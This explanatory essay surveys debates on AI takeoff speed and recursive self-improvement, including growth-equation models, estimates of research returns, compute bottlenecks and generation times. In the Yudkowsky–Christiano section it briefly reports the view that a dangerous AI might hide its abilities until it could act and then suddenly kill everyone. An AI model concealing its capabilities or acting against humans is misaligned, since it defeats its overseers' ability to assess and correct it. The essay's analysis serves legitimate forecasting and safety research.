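Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence suited to particular problems. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of those problems have no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He gave a rule for predicting a possibly biased coin after M heads and N tails:

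P(heads next) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a 67% chance of heads. It can be used to estimate the bias of any coin, whereas a rule that always answers 73% works for only one sort of coin. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on some methods being more general than others in the world we live in, as these examples are, and the theorem doesn't rule out machines more general than people.

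Chollet's better argument was that a brain achieves little without a body, a culture and tools. He argued that a gifted child who grew up in the jungle would not invent physics, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people are a poor guide to what another design could do. He argued that nobody could have worked out the limits of human ability by studying the cleverest chimpanzee. He added that AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, had surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days.

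The point about chimpanzees is sound, but Go is a poor model for research because scientists have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this delay when he guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because their computers would be no faster. That would still be enough for an extremely fast takeoff.

Chollet also pointed out that self-improving processes are common. Good robots help build better robots, and rich investors have more to invest, but other parts of the system become bottlenecks, and progress ends up linear or levels off. He thought science, the closest parallel to a self-improving AI, advanced at a steady pace. Yudkowsky replied that world output has grown exponentially, and that a nuclear explosion is also a feedback loop, but a much faster one than most. But he broadly agreed that science had recently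 advanced at a linear rate, and blamed badly run human institutions. This is a significant concession, because the number of scientists has grown enormously, and science getting harder would explain the steady pace at least as well as bad institutions would.

### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted in 2018 that AI improving AI would lead to runaway growth, but disputed that the growth would come as a surprise. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and it would be almost as useful. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

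Paul Christiano proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, and a four-year doubling would require growth of 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

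Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this at length online. Yudkowsky argued that a system with 95% of the parts need not have close to 95% of the effect. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no chimpanzee has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, so a small change could greatly improve an ability that nothing had been improving. AI companies, he argued, try hard to make their systems useful and would pick up easy gains along the way. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to have a sales department. Its sales would jump when it opened one, but few companies make that mistake.

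Yudkowsky also thought weaker AI would barely show up in economic statistics. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology worked, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval takes months. A dangerous AI might hide its abilities until it could act on them. He mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

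Christiano argued that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops can suddenly start to behave differently. In a nuclear reactor where each neutron produces 1.001 new ones on average, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations, while at 0.999 it shrinks by about the same factor. The mediocre self-improver might therefore come five days before the great one instead of five years.

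Alexander doubts the comparison, because neutrons are constantly being lost and an AI's improvements needn't be. He also notes that coding assistants were already making AI research slightly easier. Yudkowsky's outcome would require the gains from such help to stop for a long time and then suddenly become enormous. That could happen, but it needs separate evidence.

### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

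The words "slow" and "gradual" have caused a lot of confusion in this debate. A takeoff is discontinuous if capability jumps far above its earlier trend, with few or no intermediate stages, and fast if it takes little time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many people who worry about AI have become less confident of a discontinuous takeoff without abandoning the idea of a fast one.

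Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast, continuous takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but which nobody would want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

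Christiano's test mixes the two ideas. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. The table sets human output at 100 and compares this with AI output that grows tenfold every year:

| Time | World output if AI output triples yearly | World output if AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the first one-year doubling | 101 | 100 |
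| 3 years before | 104 | 100 |
| 2 years before | 111 | 100 |
| 1 year before | 133 | 101 |
| Start of the one-year doubling | 200 | 113 |
| End of the one-year doubling | 400 | 225 |

If AI output triples each year, world output nearly doubles over the four years before its first one-year doubling, and any growth in human output makes up the shortfall. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff. If AI output grows tenfold each year, no four-year doubling comes first, so he would call the takeoff fast, even though AI output follows a smooth curve in both cases.

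A smooth curve can also have sudden effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the rate of progress is the same. Something similar happened on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Christiano replies that anyone who dislikes his measures should name a better one, and that he would predict gradual progress on that too.

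### How the early predictions turned out

Good was wrong about the date. According to the website Superintelligence Record, he thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. His claim about shared innovation has held up better, judging by how quickly reasoning models spread and how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. No project has yet pulled away from the rest in the way Yudkowsky described, though his prediction concerned more capable systems than anyone had in 2008.

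Chollet said in 2017 that AI was "hyper specialized" in tasks such as playing Go. This was fair then, but language models are now far broader. He also expected AI to improve through civilisation as a whole rather than through one machine working alone, and so far it has.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a bet because both expected steady growth in the near term. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 under agreed conditions, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. A comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* called the result close to a win for Yudkowsky, though it didn't yet meet the conditions.

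Even a clear win for Yudkowsky should move somebody who gave the two views equal odds only to about two to one in his favour. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A Google DeepMind system had also reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, the sort of intermediate stage Christiano expects. The result is better evidence that progress was fast than that it was discontinuous.

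Christiano has a stronger claim to be right about investment. In 2021 he expected AI investment to reach hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars before superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical. Companies now spend hundreds of billions a year on data centres. World output still grows at only about 3% a year, but this doesn't yet settle their disagreement, because Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth before superintelligence.

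### Normal technology, lossy self-improvement and weak recursion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor moved the argument from invention to use in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity, which changed almost everything, but slowly and under human control. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and customers then have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

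Yudkowsky agrees that adoption will be slow, and he concludes that AI could become dangerous before any warning signs appear in the economy. The argument from slow adoption is also weakest for AI research, because leading AI companies already use their own models for research and don't need a regulator's permission. Hospitals and law firms could take decades to adopt AI without delaying a self-improvement loop inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a model doesn't become good at real work through laboratory tests alone, so the loop would still depend on slow feedback from outside.

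Nathan Lambert, who used to lead post-training for the OLMo models, argued in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* in March 2026 that AI is already improving AI but that friction will waste much of the gain. He argues that agents are good at optimising one number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers balance many goals. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, and that people will continue to decide which projects get the chips.

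He is particularly doubtful about adding more agents, and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that n agents can divide among themselves. If p is 90%, ten agents make the work about five times faster, but 10,000 agents make it only about ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. The law applies to a fixed p, but if AI learned to do most of the remaining work and p rose to 99%, the limit would rise to 100 times. Lambert thinks the remaining work is mainly intuition and managing complexity, and that models will not take these over from top researchers soon.

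He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. That is hard to check without an agreed scale, because the same progress could be linear on an index with arbitrary units and exponential in the length of tasks that AI can do. He thinks AI might still become a replacement for most remote workers, but not through a fast takeoff.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, also distinguished weak recursion from strong recursion in Hyperdimensional (2026). In weak recursion, a technology helps people make better versions of it, as railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself, which Ball says has never happened. He wrote after METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024–25. Ball considers this good evidence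 of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, since people probably specified most of the tasks and set the company's goals.

The finding fits Lambert's picture too, because he expects AI to help most with well-specified tasks. But a doubled rate is also consistent with the early part of an accelerating curve.

Yudkowsky's reply applies to Ball's railway example as well as Chollet's similar robot example, because familiar feedback loops can run at very different speeds. Ball says weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than any seen so far. His distinction is therefore more useful for judging who controls AI development than for predicting its speed. A laboratory whose staff still made one important decision a month would be an example of weak recursion, but it might progress almost as fast as a laboratory with no staff.

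## When the feedback loop speeds itself up

Economists have an equation that, like Bostrom's formula, includes effort and difficulty, and they can compare it with past growth. The equation gives a precise condition for AI research to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

### The growth equation

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology. Most recent models of AI improving AI are versions of it:

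dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes the two forces easier to see:

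growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If λ and β are both 1, researchers have to double their effort every time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady. According to Cunningham and colleagues, fields from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1.

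With β at 1, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If r is 0.7, each takes 23% more. The difference soon becomes very large, as this table shows for a first doubling of six months:

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
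| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 14 months | 39 months | 15 years |

At r = 1.2, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into just under four years, which is a finite-time singularity.

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. When AI first takes over the research, a company could run far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones, so progress might speed up sharply before it starts to slow. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a tenth of the usual six months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency doubles eleven times before the pace falls back to one doubling every six months. Those eleven doublings would take a little under two years, instead of five and a half at the old pace.

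The equation also describes researchers who become more numerous but not more intelligent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion". It may understate what would happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimating the return to research

Nobody observes λ or β directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must have been growing equally fast, which gives:

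r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked for the first of these growth rates in several fields. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Over shorter periods, it doubled every four to six months in language translation and every four months in Go. Outside AI, nearly half of all families of algorithms hardly improved over several decades, at least on very large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

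Eth and Davidson give the most weight to language models. One estimate is that training efficiency doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. This estimate leaves out improvements in post-training and scaffolds. Another estimate is that the amount of text a model of fixed ability can process per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but some of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson choose a figure between the two, six months. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, so r is probably above 1.

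They measure that effort by the number of human researchers. This makes r look too high, because it leaves out the chips companies use for experiments, whose number has also grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the growth of each input, weighted by how much a laboratory spends on it. For example, a laboratory might spend a third of its research budget on staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on computing power, which grows 3.3-fold. Its research effort would then grow about threefold a year. Those growth rates are realistic, but laboratories don't publish how they split their budgets.

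The estimate of r is very sensitive to both growth rates:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effort doubles yearly | Effort triples yearly | Effort quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (doubles every eight months) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4-fold (doubles every six months) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (the highest recent estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

More careful statistics haven't solved the problem. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it, and the data on effort and results are very imperfect. Ho and Whitfill want experiments because better analysis of the same data is unlikely to settle the question.

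Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated how large a software intelligence explosion would be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They drew r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

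The size of the explosion depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, and there is even less evidence about that. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, then had others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, its author accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make a dramatic explosion more likely. The 60% and 20% are therefore informed guesses.

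### Is the loop strong enough yet?

People still do a good deal of AI research, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency currently raises research effort by less than 1%. For self-sustaining acceleration, the condition is then:

r × (percentage rise in R for each 1% rise in A) > 1

With full automation the second factor is 1, so the condition is just r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the whole product for late 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to link efficiency to research effort.

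The paper sets r at 1, assuming that efficiency and effort both triple every year. Judging by past models, one extra ECI point takes about 15% more training computation, and the paper assumes that 15% more algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect. With r at 1, the loop sustains acceleration only if research effort grows at least as fast as efficiency, so a model that scores one point higher has to raise research effort by about 15%.

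When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the total gain would be more than ninefold.

This is the best public calculation of its kind, but changing any of several assumptions could reverse the result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate in the paper suggests, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But effort may be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower r and raise the threshold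 unless efficiency growth sped up to match.

The fourfold figure is self-reported and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, very likely too high. It comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also measures people's own productivity, and their labour is only one input to research. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is plausibly above twofold. A twofold gain would be just 4% per point.

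Averaging over 16 points hides any change along the way, and this error runs in the other direction. The early models may have contributed almost nothing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each contributed a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising, so the average probably understates the loop's current strength if the fourfold figure is right.

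The paper also sketches a way to estimate the benefit per point without surveys. Older data suggest that a one-point gain in ECI is worth as much as having 15–30% more computing power for running AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI gives the effect on total research effort. Even at 30%, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget this way to reach the threshold. No laboratory has published its share, but according to the paper, this spending is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments, which supports the paper's cautious conclusion.

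The assumption that better algorithms can substitute for computing power may be the most important one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in pretraining algorithms have been worth a 2.5-fold increase in computing power each year for the largest models, but only a 1.5-fold increase for small ones. If new methods help only those who also train bigger models, better algorithms will raise capability less on a fixed stock of chips than assumed in the calculation. In the most extreme case they consider, capability stops rising until more chips arrive. On the other hand, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they knew larger models were coming. Without more chips, they would look for methods that work better for small models.

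### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

According to Cunningham and colleagues, even a loop that passes the threshold might speed up progress only in the narrow capability it needs, which is improving algorithms, and not in the broad capabilities that affect the economy. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI could plausibly surpass the best researchers at speeding up training code while still being mediocre at running a company.

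Whether faster progress in algorithmic efficiency spreads to broad capabilities depends on how much each efficiency gain adds to them. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last but adds half as much broad capability. Efficiency then accelerates, while broad capability grows more and more slowly, and its total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. This could happen if broad skills need data that better algorithms can't supply. Ord similarly doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kind of system good at work whose answers can't be reliably scored.

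A narrow success could still turn into a broad one. For example, AI working on benchmarks might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use, as Sutton wants. Either discovery would help with almost any task.

AI may be unable to help with some parts of algorithm research, which would set a limit like the one in Amdahl's law. If AI can improve only a process that takes half of the training computation, making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computation by 45%, but no improvement can cut it by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the computation. The same happens if an algorithm is close to its ceiling. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

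In an experiment by METR that fits this pattern, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress had almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, and later models may get further. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that cheap early gains will continue.

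### Revenue, chips and other laboratories

So far the model has assumed a fixed number of chips. In reality, better AI brings in money, and companies spend much of it on more chips and data, which produce better AI. When the model includes these economic loops, their strengths add to that of the research loop. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops have a combined strength of 0.5, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because their total of 1.1 is above the threshold of 1.

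By the same arithmetic, buying training chips could be enough by itself if each ECI point raised output, and with it investment in chips, by about 15%. Nothing like this has happened in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

The loop is much stronger within AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year, though it is hard to say how much of that growth came from better models. The companies get most of their money from investors, so their spending depends on investors' expectations as well as revenue. This reliance on investors can strengthen the loop for a while, then weaken it suddenly if expectations fall.

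The economic loop is also slower than the software loop because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The economic loop could start slowly and still become strong in the long run. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a software loop from one that also improves chip technology and a "full-stack" loop that adds chip production. They argue that the latter two could still accelerate to very high speeds if the software loop stalled. They think each loop might increase effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That range is too wide to show much about when progress would stop, but it suggests that a limit on software need not end the process.

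Calculations for one company can miss another source of feedback. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. For AI research, this number is the ratio of a later gain to the small gain that led to it, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. If it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next.

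Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, so neither could sustain acceleration alone. Each also gains 0.3 units of improvement from every unit the other makes, through papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. When both improve by one unit, each gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 units in the next round, so together they can sustain acceleration. Measurements at Anthropic alone could therefore understate the strength of the loop across the industry.

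### The time each generation takes

The growth equation describes continuous improvement, in which each gain immediately helps produce the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, because researchers have to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

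Take a case in which the speed of improvement is proportional to the square of A:

dA/dt = A²

If A starts at 1 and the unit of time is six months, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly six months. Now suppose that each generation takes six months and adds the same A² all at once:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

After six months, A is only 2. It then grows faster than any exponential, as a comparison with tenfold growth per generation shows:

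| Time | A with the squared rule | A with tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 10 |
| 1 year | 6 | 100 |
| 1½ years | 42 | 1,000 |
| 2 years | 1,806 | 10,000 |
| 2½ years | 3.3 million | 100,000 |
| 3 years | 10.7 trillion | 1 million |

However large A becomes, it is finite at every date, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. This holds for any rule for A, as long as generations can't become shorter than some minimum.

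A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. If the nth generation takes 12/n months (12 months for the first, six for the second, four for the third), more than 12,000 generations fit into ten years. But the total time still grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation brings an enormous improvement. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and even tiny improvements produce a singularity, provided that they add up without limit.

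Burtsev's model puts a similar limit on speed. If each gain leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next cycle, and a cycle takes six months, extra gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Adding staff or chips can raise this limit only by shortening the cycle or increasing the 1.5 multiplier.

Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also speed up training runs and experiments, so the feedback loop gets shorter with each cycle. This could continue for a good while, but probably not indefinitely. Ord points out that different loops take very different lengths of time, from seconds for rewriting a scaffold to months for pretraining and decades for replacing the machines that make advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements soon if the slower parts stayed the same.

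Ord therefore expects a different pattern from a singularity, though he presents it as plausible rather than certain. Progress is exponential at first, at human speed. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes a much faster exponential, then levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

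His result also changes how to read the estimates of r and the 15% threshold. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten points a month, capability would stay finite at every date, even though the first three months look like the start of a singularity. A few months of measurements cannot establish whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Ord suggests that laboratories report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because a minimum generation time would limit how explosive the process could become.

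Even a single speed-up could matter a great deal. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed the same, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

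## Computing power as a limit

The growth equation treats research effort as one quantity, but AI research needs both thinking and experiments. A million AI systems working as researchers could propose more training methods in a day than their laboratory could test in a year. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which methods will work, so the systems would have to wait for chips to test them. Running the systems would also take chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

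Better planning would get more out of each experiment, but people who doubt that software alone can cause an intelligence explosion think this gain is limited. In their view, even after researchers have made their experiments as efficient as they can, each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down however many researchers there were.

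### How well labour can replace computing power

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = (aKˢ + (1 − a)Lˢ)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (human or artificial), and a is the weight of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will increase its computing power per researcher by σ%.

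Suppose that the two inputs have equal weights and that K stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then s is −1 and the formula becomes:

R = 2 / (1 + 1/L)

Ten times as much labour raises R from 1 to 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it only to 2. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches 1:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
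| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | No ceiling |

These figures don't account for research getting harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025) include this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and work out when progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the return to research, r, must also be above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, so progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

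If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1 − a). Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so r would have to be above 3. None of their central estimates of r is that high.

### What the laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If the laboratories kept their costs down, their response to this change should reveal σ:

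ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. This version gives a σ of 2.58, so labour would be a very good substitute for computing power.

In the second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The input is the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing needed for a frontier training run. The estimated σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

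The two versions give different results because the first uses the price of a unit of computing, while the second uses the cost of an experiment at frontier size. If a unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper while frontier training runs become a hundred times larger, an experiment at frontier size costs ten times as much as before. Suppose the laboratory now spends a larger share of its budget on computing. Under the first version, it is buying more of something that got cheaper, which suggests that computing and labour are substitutes. Under the second, it is spending more because computing got more expensive and labour couldn't replace it, which suggests that they are complements.

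There is some reason to distrust the first version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate. But the second version has worse data. Laboratories don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every laboratory and every year, so the number of frontier experiments, the input this version is about, never changes in their data. The same estimate of training computing appears on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why it accounts for 98% of the variation.

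There are only 27 observations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The staff numbers include people who work on products and operations. Neither estimate deserves much weight, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on whether research needs near-full-scale experiments.

### Where research computing goes

Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 also casts doubt on the one-third ratio. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training" that year and $1 billion on "research". The research figure spreads costs over several years, and Epoch AI took the actual spending to be $2 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two categories, so Epoch AI added them together and estimated that the final runs cost only about $500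 million. Much of what OpenAI called training was therefore probably experiments.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their spending to list their shares. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data and models they never released, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either company. MiniMax's higher share might mean that a company behind the frontier can skip some experiments by copying what works. Z.ai's share doesn't fit that explanation, and the estimates are rough.

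Companies that spend so much on experiments presumably can't easily replace those experiments with more staff. But the same figures suggest that AI researchers could cut waste. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs, during debugging and after failures. AI researchers could reduce that idle time by working around the clock. If they also learned as much from one experiment as people learn from ten, the laboratory would in effect have ten times as many chips for research. That would be a large gain, but sceptics argue that it can't be repeated indefinitely.

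### Could smaller experiments be enough?

Tom Davidson, who also worked on estimates of r, answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of σ from ordinary industries imply ceilings of about 2 to 100. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, which gives a ceiling between 5 and 6. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by a factor of many thousands.

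The industrial estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was a factor of six. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Reorganising takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

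He also finds the lower ceilings hard to believe, because unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise all the laboratory's software. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts even one below 30, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He has discussed this with AI researchers, but his view is still an intuition about the point in dispute.

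Davidson infers that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't slow an explosion much until its late stages. He estimates that 1,000 times as much labour would make research 10 to 32 times faster, a range that leaves more room for doubt than his conclusion does. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, where an explosion means that effective training computation grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

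His best argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. When both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, so r again only has to be above 1.

A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close to frontier size. Better algorithms don't let a laboratory run more of these if it uses the same improvements to build a stronger frontier model. But Forethought notes that over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that small experiments can lead to progress, although companies kept building larger models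 during this period, and some of the progress may have depended on that.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small models with and without certain changes and measured how much computation each change saved. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older kind of network called an LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

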